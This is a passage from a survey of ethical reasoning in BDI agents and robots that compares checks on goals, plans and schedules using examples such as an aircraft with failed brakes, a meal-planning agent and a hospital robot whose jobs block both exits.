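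This is a good argument against settling ethical choices long before a flight. It is weaker against a planner that tests plans during the emergency, because the agent could send it the same information. Ethan already sends the planner the concerns relevant to the current situation.

Ethan is also limited by the assumption that the aircraft is in exactly one context at a time and that the designer knows all the contexts in advance. If two contexts overlap, and the policy for one ranks damage to lights while the policy for the other ranks noise, the agent may have no way to compare the damage with the noise. Dennis and colleagues suggest that in an unknown context the aircraft could send its general concerns to another program that represents the place, which would return the concrete outcomes that violate them there.

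Comparing plans also lets the agent break a rule when every alternative is worse. Dennis and colleagues contrast this with Matteo Turilli's view that a machine's moral constraints are prohibitions that apply before it acts. Turilli reasons that people can disregard a constraint and accept the punishment, but the threat of punishment has no effect on a machine. However, if a governor like Arkin's vetoed all three routes in the brake-failure case, the aircraft would keep rolling straight ahead, the worst of the three.

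This objection applies to any veto, including one in a planner that tests plans one at a time and discards those that fail. It doesn't apply to every planning-time check, since the planner of Grandi and colleagues also ranks plans when all of them violate something, and so would find a least bad route.

The third reason is privacy. Dennis and colleagues could have sent the whole ethical policy to the planner and asked for the most ethical plan, but they chose not to because this would reveal the policy, which they consider undesirable in some cases. For example, the planner might be a route-finding service that another company runs for many operators. An operator might not want that company to know how it ranks damage to its own aircraft against damage to other people's property. Keeping the policy out of the planner would also let the operator change its ranking without involving the company.

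The privacy is only partial, because the planner still receives the list of relevant concerns and can work out part of the ranking if it observes which plan the agent carries out. A left turn in the brake-failure case would reveal that the operator considers hitting the runway lights less serious than hitting a person or a manned aircraft. Privacy is the only one of the three reasons that depends on separating the agent from the planner. Someone who trusts the planner, or who publishes the policy anyway, does not need this privacy.

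### The planner still predicts the harm

In Ethan, the planner predicts which ethical concerns a plan may violate and labels the plan with them. The agent then weighs those violations during deliberation. It cannot check the labels, so a wrong label can reverse its choice.

The brake-failure case shows how easily this could happen. There are runway lights on both sides, but the label for the right turn omits them, which is harmless because that turn already has a worse violation. If the planner had also overlooked the member of staff, the label would include only damage to the aircraft itself, at rank 1. The agent would then prefer the right turn to the left and drive towards a person, even though it had applied its policy correctly.

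Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) show in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* that the agent chooses, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". This claim is limited to the agent's beliefs, which may include wrong labels, and to the available plans, so the planner may have missed a better one.

Ethan only partly replaces checking plans during planning, because it still depends on a planner that can trace the consequences of a route, as the planners in the previous section do. A designer who moves the weighing into the agent doesn't have to build the ranking into the planner, but tracing the consequences may be the harder task.

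### Harm as a means

Lindner and colleagues were discussing Ethan when they made the criticism, mentioned earlier, that the ranking does not single out harm used as a means. They also classify the approach as consequentialist despite its "deontological flavour", because it judges plans by their ultimate consequences.

The trolley cases illustrate the objection. If each death violated a separate concern and all these concerns had the same rank, Ethan would choose one death over five, whether the agent had to pull a lever or push a man off a bridge. With a single concern such as "do not kill people", Ethan could not distinguish one death from five, because both plans would violate the same concern.

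A programmer could add a concern against using a person's death as a means and rank it highest. Pushing the man would violate it and pulling the lever would not, so Ethan would pull the lever but refuse to push, with no change to the plan order. However, the planner would need to detect when a death is a means, which requires the repeated reruns that Lindner and colleagues describe. The objection is therefore a fair criticism of Ethan's list of concerns, but not of when Ethan makes the choice.

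The label "consequentialist" only partly fits. A collision is a consequence, but turning left when the rules require a right turn is wrong in itself. Dennis describes the ranking as an implementation of prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them.

A test for means can also go wrong. In Dennis's inputs for the smart home that would not evacuate, people leaving the house has a value of −1 and people being safe has a value of 10. In a fire, people are safe only if they leave, so the home must intend a bad consequence to keep them safe, which the doctrine of double effect forbids. An agent like Ethan would avoid this problem if its policy ranked letting people stay in a fire as worse than making them go outside.

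### A better plan that nobody proposed

An agent that selects among plans cannot choose one it was not given. If a fourth route off the runway would have harmed nothing but the planner did not propose it, Ethan would still turn left and damage the lights. Ethan asks for new plans only when it has none left to try. In the intruder case, if returning to base had failed, the agent would have attempted the emergency landing before asking the planner for a better plan.

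The problem is more serious for a system that never requests new plans. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes a governor that assesses a robot's existing options and removes all but the most ethical. If the robot's controller generates only ways of doing its job, those options might not include helping a person in danger.

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues use this objection as the starting point for a new design. They note that preventing harm, as Asimov's first law demands, may require a robot to do something it would never consider for its ordinary task. An earlier version had the controller propose every possible task, which was practical only because the experiment divided the floor into a grid and treated each square as one option.

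The new design adds an ethical layer between the part of the robot that chooses tasks and the part that turns a task into movements. It works as follows:

1. The controller proposes tasks, for example walking to one of two objects.
2. A simulation predicts where each task would take the robot and any person nearby.
3. A decision module, written in BDI style, checks whether the person would come too close to danger under every proposed task.
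4. If so, a planner module generates further tasks, and the simulation tests those as well.
5. The decision module compares all the tasks and selects one.

The comparison follows Asimov's laws in order, starting with the person's distance from danger, then the robot's obedience to a command, then the robot's own distance from danger. Bremner and colleagues chose these laws because they are simple and familiar, and do not recommend them as a code for real robots. Unlike Ethan, the module takes some account of degree. If two tasks both bring the person too close to danger, it prefers the one that leaves more distance, but it treats tasks that keep the person beyond a safe distance as equally good on that measure.

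They tested the design with two small humanoid robots in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One robot stood in for a person and walked towards a dangerous object, A. The other carried the ethical layer and was on its way to a safe object, B. Its controller proposed only A and B, and neither task would have kept the "person" away from danger. The planner module then added three points on the person's predicted path. The third was too close to A. Either of the others would have worked, and the robot chose the first because it would be further from danger there. When it approached, the "person" stopped, and the robot walked on to B. In another trial, the robot was ordered to go to A, and it intercepted the "person" before obeying.

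Here the robot protected the "person" only when it had the extra plans. But the conditions were favourable, because the robot playing the person was slower and always stopped when the other robot came within half a metre, whereas a real person might walk around it. Bremner and colleagues report one representative trial for each setting. They also admit that their method of generating plans does not generalise well, since it depends on features of this scenario, and that even here it is unlikely to find the best plan.

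For future work, they suggest a learning method that searches more widely for plans that are likely to be ethical. Such a method needs a single overall score for each plan. They had given up such a score in their own decision module because it made decisions harder for people to understand and verify.

Their reply to the objection relies on bringing ethics into the construction of plans. The planner module looks for places where the robot can block the path to danger, rather than generating tasks at random. The final comparison still takes place at selection, but an ethical aim has already shaped the options. A planner that searches for permissible plans from the start does the same thing more systematically, if it has a good enough model of the situation.

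### Weighing values instead of ranking them

Ethan's strict ranking suits emergencies in which one kind of harm is plainly worse than another, but everyday choices are often different. *No Pizza for You*, by Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, describes a BDI agent that arranges meals for an elderly person and has to balance four of the user's values: desire, health, wealth and sustainability. If health always came first, the user would never get a pizza, even if she had eaten well all week.

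Each value v has a target T(v) and a current level of satisfaction S(v), which falls over time if nothing promotes it. The programmer labels plans with their effects on these levels. The agent then looks for the course of action that minimises the sum, over all values, of

sal(v, g) · (max{T(v) − S(v), 0})²

where sal(v, g) is the salience of the value for the goal g, or how much it matters there. A value that has reached its target adds nothing. Because of the square, one large shortfall counts for more than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

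Choosing pizza for a meal has only one label, a gain of 20 in desire. The expense and the harm to the user's health appear in the later plans for fetching and eating it, so an agent that looked only at the first step would find nothing against pizza. Cranefield and colleagues therefore represent all the options as a tree, in which each goal branches into alternative plans and each plan into its subgoals. A constraint solver, a program that finds the best combination of choices under given conditions, selects a path through the whole tree before the agent starts. The solver makes this selection during deliberation, but it evaluates something close to a complete plan.

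In one example, all targets are 100, all values have equal salience, and the current levels are 110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability. Adding each meal's effects to those levels and applying the formula gives these results, where a lower total is better:

| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 | 6,554 |
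| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 | 7,641 |
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 | 9,521 |
| Pizza from a multinational | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 | 11,150 |

The frozen meal is the best choice under the printed formula because it improves the two values that are furthest below their targets. The extra pleasure of a pizza does not count, since desire is already above 100. However, Cranefield and colleagues report that their solver chose the local pizza for these levels, which does not follow from the formula as they print it. Their other results are easier to understand: the solver chose the frozen meal when all four values were equally important, and toast when saving money overrode everything else.

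Weights are useful for choosing meals but dangerous in the brake-failure case, where they could justify steering towards the member of staff if the aircraft were expensive enough. A designer could rank serious harms strictly and use weights only to choose among the plans that remain.

The meal agent's priorities change with what the user has recently had, so it can choose differently from the same menu on different days. Ethan, by contrast, remembers which plans it has tried for a goal, but its ranking stays the same within a context.

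### Several advisers and an arbiter

Both agents rely on one program to label every plan with all the relevant effects, which is difficult when the concerns are very different. A physical simulation can predict a collision, but it is little help in judging whether a plan invades somebody's privacy, which may depend on where information goes and who can read it.

One response is to give each concern its own reasoner. Dennis describes a governor with separate reasoners for safety, privacy, dignity and politeness, all of which report to an ethical arbiter. In a version written in Jason, the BDI language that Cranefield and colleagues also used, these components are BDI agents. When the agent that carries out actions reaches a decision that its developer has marked as ethically relevant, it queries the reasoners, and each suggests an action. The arbiter can select among these suggestions by comparing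 utilities or by applying rules about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden.

This arrangement moves more of the ethical reasoning into deliberation than Ethan does, because the reasoners assess the options themselves instead of relying on a planner's labels. It also leaves the BDI interpreter unchanged, whereas Ethan needed a modified one. Developers can cover a new concern by writing another reasoner.

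The missing-alternatives objection still applies, however, in a different form. Suppose a robot is inspecting a damaged building with a human colleague. The safety reasoner suggests ordering her to leave, and a reasoner for personal autonomy suggests letting her carry on. Both might accept a warning followed by a shorter inspection. If each reasoner proposes only its first choice, the arbiter never receives that option.

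## The case for judging goals before any plan is made

Ethan ranks the ways of reaching a goal but does not test the goal itself. A goal check tests the goal before the agent adopts it, so a goal that fails never reaches a planner or a plan library. This works only if a goal can be right or wrong independently of the means used to reach it.

### Four combinations of goal and plan

Suppose a robot runs errands in a care home. One resident, Mrs Hall, is often in pain. She also has dementia and can no longer understand legal documents. A nurse asks the robot to make sure she gets her painkillers, and her nephew asks it to get her to sign a document that gives him her house.

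| | Acceptable plan | Wrong plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptable goal:** Mrs Hall has her painkillers | collect them from the home's pharmacy | take them from another resident's drawer |
| **Wrong goal:** Mrs Hall has signed away her house | bring her the document, a pen and her glasses | keep her painkillers from her until she signs |

A plan counts as wrong here if it contains a wrong action or does harm beyond the goal itself. There is nothing wrong with wanting Mrs Hall to have her painkillers, so a goal check would not prevent the theft from the drawer, and the agent needs a check on the plan to do that.

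The nephew's errand is the opposite case. Bringing someone a pen and her glasses is harmless, so a principle based only on the actions would permit the plan. A principle based on the final state would forbid it, provided the modeller had listed the loss of the house as a harm. Some tests of plans, such as the doctrine of double effect, also test the goal, and a program could run that part before planning.

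If the agent checks only plans, rejecting a wrong one may not help. Suppose the planner first proposes withholding the painkillers, and the check rejects this. The planner keeps searching and finds the plan with the pen and glasses, which still gets the nephew the house and passes if the check covers only actions.

Just war theory separates the decision to go to war from conduct during it. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, expects people to keep control of that decision for the near future, and therefore considers conduct the more pressing matter for autonomous weapons. Other machines could likewise check only their conduct if all their goals came from people who had already judged them. The care-home robot takes requests from visitors, so it cannot assume that anyone has judged its goals.

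### Why a wrong goal should not reach the planner

An ordinary planner cannot reject the goal it is given, so it would look for a way to get the signature just as it would look for a way to deliver the painkillers.

The risk of missing an immoral plan may be greater in a BDI agent, because many BDI interpreters try another plan for the same goal when one fails. If the goal is wrong, the plan check has to catch every one of these plans, while rejecting the goal itself would take only one correct judgment.

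Rejecting a goal early can also save computation, because a planner may have to exhaust its options before it can report that no acceptable plan exists. Jones and Wray (2024), in *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, give the example of a robot that has to patrol a room when a line of crates blocks off half of it. A person who knows the job would see at once that the robot cannot succeed alone, but the robot would find out only through an exhaustive search. They suggest giving it knowledge about the task so that it can recognise such cases sooner. Knowledge about wrong goals could save a search in the same way, as long as applying it takes little computation and does not require working out how the agent would reach the goal, which is the planner's job.

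Developers can also examine an agent's goals before it runs. Ethan relies on something similar. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), its design assumes that testing or verification has already made its normal reasoning ethical. Relying on advance checks is reasonable for an aircraft with a fixed mission but not for a robot that accepts new errands from anyone in the building.

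### The ETHICAA judgement process

ETHICAA, a French research project on ethical autonomous agents, developed a judgement process for BDI agents. The project's report, *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017), uses "deliberation" in Bratman's narrow sense of deciding what to bring about. A check on goals would belong in that step.

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, define the process in four stages:

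1. *Awareness.* The agent derives a set of beliefs, B, and a set of desires, D, from the state of the world.
2. *Evaluation.* From its set of actions, A, it picks out the desirable ones and the feasible ones. An action is desirable if the agent wants to do it or wants its consequences, and feasible if its conditions hold.
3. *Goodness.* The agent picks out the moral actions. It uses "value supports", which link an action in some situation to a value, as giving to a poor person supports generosity. It also uses moral rules of the form ⟨w, o, m⟩, where w is a situation, o is an action or a value, and m is a verdict on it, such as "immoral".
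4. *Rightness.* The agent applies several ethical principles. Each returns true or false for an action, depending on whether the action is feasible, desirable and moral. The agent ranks the principles by preference and selects the actions that do best by that ranking.

*Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, by Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, describes a BDI agent for trading shares. The selected actions then go to the agent's usual deliberation function, which forms an intention.

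The last two stages are separate because moral rules can conflict with one another and with what the agent wants. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017) illustrate this in *Jugement éthique dans le processus de décision d’un agent BDI* with a man who is hiding a friend from a killer. The killer asks where the friend is and will kill the man instead if he does not answer. The man's moral rules forbid lying and endangering others, and he desires to avoid trouble with the killer. Either a truthful answer or a lie would break one of the rules. Refusing to answer would break neither but would go against his desire.

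His preferred principle permits any feasible action supported by a moral rule or a desire, and all three options pass. He breaks the tie with another principle, which permits only actions that violate no moral rule, so he refuses to answer. The process never assesses his desire to avoid trouble. Under the preferred principle, any desire is enough to make an action right.

The same is true of the program that Cointe and colleagues wrote to demonstrate the process. Its main character, Robin Hood, desires to court Marian and to steal from anyone rich. His only positive moral rule favours generosity to the poor, and Paul is the only poor person. Robin's preferred principle requires an action that is both moral and desired, but there is none. His second principle permits moral actions that he does not desire, so he gives to Paul. His third permits desired actions if nothing about them is immoral.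 Stealing from Prince John satisfies it because none of Robin's rules forbids stealing from the rich. If Paul stopped being poor, stealing from the prince would become one of Robin's rightful actions.

The ETHICAA process judges actions and treats desires as input. A moral rule can include a desire in its situation w. A designer could therefore declare a gift immoral when the giver wants a favour in return, but the verdict would still apply to the gift, not the desire. A designer could also add "adopt this goal" to the set of actions for the process to judge. Cointe and colleagues do not do this, and for simplicity they consider only immediate actions.

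The trading experiment shows a practical effect of judging actions alone. Cointe and colleagues simulated a market with two ethical agents, eight profit-seeking agents without ethics and, for each asset, ten agents that traded at random. Under the ethical agents' rules, trading shares in EDF, the French energy producer, was both moral, because nuclear power helps to limit climate change, and immoral, because it does not promote renewable energy. All their principles excluded immoral actions, so they never traded EDF shares.

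In the portfolio that Cointe and colleagues plot, the number of EDF shares never changes. Someone who objects to nuclear power might prefer to sell them, but the agents' rules made selling as wrong as buying. A judgement about the goal, such as owning no shares in nuclear power, would have favoured selling.

### A patrol robot that keeps its goal

Jones and Wray set out to bring ethical constraints into both planning and "goal formulation", or deciding what the agent should accomplish. They simulated a maritime warehouse as a grid of squares. A robot has to patrol the edge of the room, visiting a set share of the edge squares within a set number of moves. Crates block its way, and a square with a barrel takes twice as long to cross. The robot also has a norm to avoid entering any square occupied by a person.

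The robot plans its route with A\*, and Jones and Wray encoded the norm in two ways. In the deontological version, the planner treats an occupied square as illegal, like a wall. In the utilitarian version, the robot may enter the square, but doing so adds a penalty, c, to the route's cost. In one of their examples, a detour around a person costs 4. Going straight through costs 3 if c is 1 and 5 if c is 3, so the robot takes the detour only when c is 3.

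They compared the two versions in a "consensus" layout, where the robot can easily avoid people, and in a "dilemma" layout, where avoiding them takes a long detour. In some runs, the robot could also revise its own planning, which they call metacognition. The decisions in the table are cycles of the robot's reasoning program:

| Layout | Encoding of the norm | Decisions | Avoided people | Completed patrol |
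|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | prohibition | 5,055 | yes | yes |
| Consensus | c = 2 | 587 | no | yes |
| Consensus | c = 9 | 5,915 | yes | yes |
| Consensus | c = 2, with metacognition | 6,928 | yes | yes |
| Dilemma | prohibition | 3,639 | yes, by not moving | no |
| Dilemma | c = 5 | 1,448 | no | yes |
| Dilemma | c = 9 | 14,654 | no | yes |
| Dilemma | prohibition, with metacognition | 3,913 | no | yes |

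In the consensus layout, the prohibition and the high cost both kept the robot away from people, but the prohibition took fewer decisions because the planner had fewer routes to examine. With a cost of only 2, the robot disturbed someone even though it could easily have gone around. In the dilemma layout, the detour would have taken too many moves, so the planner found no plan under the prohibition. It found one with the high cost, but it needed ten times as many decisions as with a cost of 5, and the robot still disturbed people.

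Metacognition changed both results that Jones and Wray considered undesirable. When the prohibition left no acceptable route, the robot allowed itself to disturb one person and planned again. When a low penalty led it through an occupied square even though it had moves to spare, it raised the penalty to 5 and planned again.

Both remedies change how the robot applies the norm, but not its goal of patrolling. For the dilemma, Jones and Wray suppose that the patrol is critical and that disturbing people matters less. The designers made this judgement about the goal before the robot began to plan. If the patrol were routine and the person in the way were a medic treating an injured worker, the robot should postpone the patrol.

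Jones and Wray write that metacognition can also modify goals, and they expect to encode ethical obligations as additional goals. But the robot had the same goal throughout these runs, so the results are evidence about ethical planning and not about choosing goals ethically. The results also come from a simple simulation with one planning algorithm.

### Goals that depend on their means

The main objection to a goal check is that many goals are neither right nor wrong until the agent knows how it could reach them. In the trolley problem, the goal of saving five people is the same whether the agent has to pull a lever or push a man off a footbridge, so a goal check gives the same result in both cases. Whether most of a robot's errands are right or wrong, including patrolling a warehouse and fetching painkillers, also depends on how the robot would carry them out.

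Cointe and colleagues make the related claim that an action can be right only in comparison with the other actions available. Many people would accept that a starving orphan may steal an apple, but the theft would no longer be right if he could get one honestly. His goal is the same in both situations, so judging the goal alone cannot show whether the theft is justified. Grandi and colleagues avoid this difficulty by attaching ethical judgements to the results of plans.

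A strict goal check could reject any goal that the agent might reach by wrong means, but the agent could reach almost any goal that way, so it would hardly ever act. A looser check could accept any goal that the agent can reach by acceptable means, but finding out whether such means exist requires a planner. Without a planner, a goal check can usefully reject only the goals that are wrong however the agent pursues them, such as cheating Mrs Hall out of her house.

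Even these goals can be hard to recognise. A planner might represent the nephew's goal as "the document is signed", which could equally describe a harmless goal, such as getting a birthday card signed. The goal check also needs information about what the document does and whether Mrs Hall understands it.

In a BDI agent, the line between goals and means depends on how the programmer divides up the task. A plan for getting Mrs Hall her painkillers might contain the subgoal "have the tablets from the next room". If the agent tests each subgoal before adopting it, it can prevent the theft without testing the plan. If the plan lists taking the tablets as a single action, the goal check does not cover it. Testing subgoals in isolation is also risky, because a subgoal such as bringing a pen seems harmless unless the agent considers the goal it serves.

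### Returning a failed goal to deliberation

A defender of the goal check can treat its verdict as provisional and reconsider it in light of the planner's result. This requires a planner that can report failure. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024) describes a small program in the logic language Prolog that can list the ethical plans leading to a goal. In the paper's example, it finds two. Adding another action that reaches the goal doesn't produce a third, because the action also causes a fact that fails the ethical test. If that action were the only way to reach the goal, the program would find no plan.

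An empty result alone does not tell the agent whether the goal is impossible or whether it can reach the goal only by wrong means. The agent can find out by planning again without the ethical test. The full loop would then run as follows:

1. The agent checks the goal and rejects it if it is wrong by any means.
2. The planner looks for a permissible plan. If it finds one, the agent commits to it.
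3. If there is none, the planner searches again without the ethical test. If it still finds nothing, the agent drops the goal as impossible for now.
4. If this second search does find a plan, the agent does not carry it out. It returns the goal to deliberation, where it can drop the goal, revise it, refer the matter to a person or, if the goal is important enough, relax the ethical constraint.
5. The agent puts a revised goal, or the old goal with a relaxed constraint, through the loop from the start.

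Suppose the pharmacy is closed and the robot could get painkillers quickly only by taking another resident's tablets. The planner finds no permissible plan, so the goal goes back to deliberation. The robot replaces it with the goal of making sure a nurse knows Mrs Hall is in pain. The new goal passes the goal check, and the planner finds a permissible plan, which is to call the nurse.

The loop also handles the case of the orphan's apple correctly, if the planner has access to all the options. The agent considers relaxing the ban on theft only after failing to find an honest way to get the apple.

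Programmers would have to build this response into the agent. Boissier and colleagues describe Cohen and Levesque's formal theory of BDI agents, in which an agent gives up a "persistent goal" only when it has achieved the goal, knows that it cannot, or has some other reason. The lack of a permissible plan would have to count as such a reason, or the agent would keep pursuing the goal. The agent should also record which goals have failed, so that it does not return to one of them when it revises a goal.

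Vanderelst and Winfield programmed a humanoid robot with part of such a loop. As Nallur describes it, a simulation predicts the consequences of the robot's plan every few seconds and checks them against Asimov's laws. If it predicts a violation, the program interrupts the plan and gives the robot new goals to reduce the harm. The robot returns to its old goals once it has achieved the new ones. A plan's predicted results can therefore change the robot's goals, but the program only suspends the old goal, without judging whether it is moral. A robot on the nephew's errand might stop to keep someone from falling and then go back for the signature.

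The loop partly answers the objection. A goal check no longer has to settle every goal in advance, and it can still stop goals that are wrong however the agent pursues them. But judging most other goals depends on information from the planner, so the goal check cannot replace a check on plans.

The loop also depends on the planner returning nothing when every plan is bad, and it will do that only if some constraints are absolute. With a penalty of 9 for disturbing a person, Jones and Wray's robot still found a route through people, so its goal would never have gone back to deliberation. A planner that ranks plans has the same problem, because it can always return the least bad one. The designer would have to limit how much harm a plan may do, so that the planner reports failure when every plan exceeds the limit.

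When the planner fails and sends a goal back, the agent must decide whether to give up the goal or relax the constraint, and the failure does not show which matters more. Jones and Wray could settle this in advance because their robot had one task and one norm. The care-home robot would need a ranking of its possible errands against its ethical constraints, including errands nobody had thought of when it was built.

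## Whether a plan can be judged before all its steps are known

When a planner returns a permissible plan, it has already chosen every step. A BDI agent often commits to a plan while some steps are undecided, and it may carry out several plans at once. A moral check during deliberation can therefore approve a plan without covering everything the agent will do.

### Plans with open subgoals

The open steps in a BDI plan are its subgoals. In *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, Yadav and Sardina (2012) give obtaining permission to land as an example of a subgoal and lifting an aircraft's flaps as an example of an action.

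Suppose that a hospital robot has to clean the floor under a bed. It selects a plan with four steps:

1. Clear the floor (subgoal).
2. Mop it (action).
3. Get it dry (subgoal).
4. Put the bed back (action).

The robot's library has two plans for clearing the floor. One pushes the bed into the next bay, if that bay is empty, and the other pushes it into the doorway of the ward's north exit. The library also has two plans for drying the floor. One is to wait, and the other is to run a noisy fan that wakes the patients. A check limited to the actions in the selected plan covers only mopping and putting the bed back, which are both harmless.

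Leaving the subgoals open is useful because the robot will know more when it reaches them. For example, it can look into the next bay before deciding where to push the bed. But the ethical check happens before the robot has this information.

One solution is to estimate the best and worst that an unfinished plan could lead to. Shaw, Farwer and Bordini (2008), in *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem*, do this for resources such as energy and time. They use a goal-plan tree, which has the same structure as the tree of options in Cranefield and colleagues' meal agent. They start at the bottom of the tree and calculate a minimum and a maximum for every branch. For a plan, they add up the requirements of its actions and subgoals. For a goal, they take the lowest minimum and the highest maximum among the alternative plans, because the agent has to complete only one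 of them.

A designer could count ethical violations in the same way. If blocking an exit and waking the patients each count as one violation, the cleaning plan has a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 2. A check based on the maximum would reject the plan even though the robot could carry it out harmlessly, while a check based on the minimum would accept it even though the robot might end up doing both harmful things.

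The plan could also pass the check on the condition that the robot picks the harmless option each time. But that option may no longer be available when the robot needs it. Once the floor is wet, the robot might learn that a new patient is about to arrive, leaving no time to wait for the floor to dry. It would then have to choose between leaving the floor slippery and using the fan.

### Two jobs and two exits

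Suppose the robot also has to repaint the door of the south exit, which is the only other way out of the ward. It locks the door before painting so that nobody touches the wet paint, and unlocks it when the paint is dry. The next bay is occupied, so the robot has to put the bed in the north doorway while it cleans. Either job alone leaves one exit open.

A BDI agent can hold several intentions at once and switch between them after each step. Here it would save time to start painting while the floor dries:

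| Step | Job | North exit | South exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | open | open |
| Push the bed into the north doorway | cleaning | blocked | open |
| Mop the floor | cleaning | blocked | open |
| Lock the south door | painting | blocked | locked |
| Paint the south door | painting | blocked | locked |
| Wait until the floor is dry | cleaning | blocked | locked |
| Put the bed back | cleaning | open | locked |
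| Unlock the south door | painting | open | open |

Nobody can leave the ward from the moment the robot locks the south door until it puts the bed back. Cleaning and painting take seven steps in total, four for one task and three for the other, which can be interleaved in 35 ways. Only two of these always leave an exit open, the ones in which the robot finishes one task before starting the other.

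A check on single plans misses the danger because each plan is safe on its own. A planning-time check misses it for the same reason if the planner receives the two goals separately. A planner can do better only if it receives both goals as one task and the robot follows the order it returns.

A check on the joint schedule can catch the danger if it covers the whole course of events. In the temporal logic that Grandi and colleagues use, the requirement is G(north open ∨ south open), which means that at least one exit is open at every step. The schedule in the table violates this formula, so the planner would look for another schedule and could find one in which the robot finishes one job before starting the other. Both exits are open in the final state, so the principles of Lindner and colleagues would miss the danger unless the modeller added a lasting fact such as "the patients were shut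 in".

Checking each action just before the robot performs it would also work here. When the robot was about to lock the south door, the check would detect that the north exit was blocked and stop the robot. The robot could then put the bed back before locking the door. This check doesn't need to predict the order of the steps. But like any test of single actions, it can miss a harm that comes later, for example if a timer locks the south door an hour after the robot has closed the north exit for the night.

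Adding conditions to the plans in the library would not reliably keep an exit open. Suppose the robot selects the painting plan only if it believes the north exit is open, and the cleaning plan only if it believes the south exit is open. An interpreter normally tests these conditions when it selects a plan, not before every step, so if the robot selects both plans at the start, when both exits are open, it can still close both. Banning all interleaving would be safe in this case, but the robot could then not respond to an alarm until the paint had dried.

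### Looking ahead through the plan library

BDI researchers have an answer to the problem of open subgoals. In *Hierarchical Planning in BDI Agent Programming Languages*, Sardina, de Silva and Padgham (2006) gave BDI agents hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, which uses ready-made recipes to divide a task into smaller tasks until only actions remain. De Silva, Padgham and Sardina note that HTN planners look ahead through the whole breakdown of a task. A BDI plan library already contains suitable recipes, because its plans divide goals into subgoals.

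In CANPlan, the language that came out of this work, the programmer marks the parts of a program where the agent should look ahead. According to *Addendum to: Summary Information for Reasoning About Hierarchical Plans* (2017), the agent takes a real step in such a part only if internal look-ahead steps find a way to complete it. For the cleaning job, this works roughly as follows:

1. The robot makes a working copy of its beliefs.
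2. It goes through the job in simulation. At each subgoal it tries a plan whose condition holds in the copy, and after each action it updates the copy with the action's effects.
3. If it gets stuck, it goes back to an earlier subgoal and tries another plan.
4. If it reaches the end, it takes the first real step.

This procedure tests only whether the agent can complete the job. A designer could easily add an ethical test, because the simulation produces a sequence of states, just as a planner does. With that test, if blocking an exit violated one of the robot's values and the next bay was free, the robot would choose that bay before it touched the bed. A check during deliberation that looks ahead in this way covers as many steps of the job as a check during planning.

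Looking ahead doesn't solve the problem of the two exits if cleaning and painting are separate intentions, because the robot looks ahead through each one alone and finds an open exit both times. To solve it, the programmer would have to put both jobs inside one marked part, and the robot would have to keep to the order of steps it found.

Looking ahead takes time, and it relies on beliefs the agent only expects to have. The robot may see that the next bay is empty and assume it will stay empty. If a porter then brings in a patient, an ordinary BDI agent would switch to the plan that uses the doorway. This flexibility is one of the main attractions of BDI agents, but the plan that passed the ethical check used the bay. The result of that check is valid only if the robot keeps to the steps it examined or looks ahead again before changing them.

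### Detecting conflicts between goals

BDI researchers have also studied what happens when an agent pursues several goals at once. In *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions*, Winikoff calls many agent platforms "surprisingly naive" about how goals affect one another. In a typical conflict, one plan sets up a condition it will need later, and another plan undoes that condition before it is used. For example, a Mars rover drives to a rock to analyse the soil there, but a plan for another goal drives it away before it can do so.

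In *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents*, Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff (2003) handled conflicts between goals by attaching summaries to the goals and plans in a goal-plan tree. The summaries record what each branch needs and what it may change, so the agent can delay a step that would undo something another plan still needs.

Shaw and colleagues gave 20 goals to an agent that reasoned about conflicts, shared effects and resources together, and compared it with an agent that started every goal without such reasoning. When resources were plentiful, the simpler agent would normally have achieved all its goals, but its plans interfered with one another and it missed some even though it had resources left. The reasoning agent achieved more goals. This is good evidence that a BDI agent can take its other intentions into account, although the test was a simulation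 and Shaw and colleagues hand-built the models used for the reasoning.

A conflict detector of this kind would not catch the hospital robot's mistake, because it detects plans that stop one another from working, and the robot can clean and paint with both exits closed. To make the detector useful for ethics, the designer has to write the ethical concern into the plans as a requirement. The cleaning plan would require the south exit to stay open while the bed blocks the north one, and the painting plan would require the north exit to stay open while the south door is locked. Locking the door would then interfere with the cleaning, so the robot would delay the painting.

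The agent has to test the combined effect of everything it is doing, because comparing plans in pairs can miss a violation. In a ward with three exits, where three jobs each close a different one, any two jobs can safely overlap, but all three together trap the patients. Adding up the violations of separate plans, as in the minimum and maximum above, also misses this. No single job traps the patients, so each has a worst case of 0 for that violation, and the sum is also 0.

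### Complete plans and incomplete models

A planner leaves no subgoals open, but its plan is complete only relative to its model, and the modeller decides how much detail the actions contain. If "repaint the south door" is a single action whose only effect is that the door is painted, the plan doesn't represent a locked exit, so no test of the plan can detect one. A BDI programmer who wrote the job as three separate steps would have made the danger easier to detect.

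The model may also be wrong about what an action does. Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, point out that a planner needs an accurate model to produce workable plans. They propose that a robot monitor its actions and revise its descriptions of them, because hardware wears out and conditions change. In their example, a rover driving between fixed points finds a route blocked or takes longer than its description of the action predicts.

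In the hospital, a planner might sensibly schedule all the cleaning before the painting. If a wheel jams and the bed stays in the north doorway, the robot will trap the patients when it locks the south door, even though the approved schedule was safe. A BDI agent that looked ahead using the same description of the bed would make the same mistake. A check during execution could prevent this if the robot can see that the bed is still blocking the doorway.

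### When the two checks must agree

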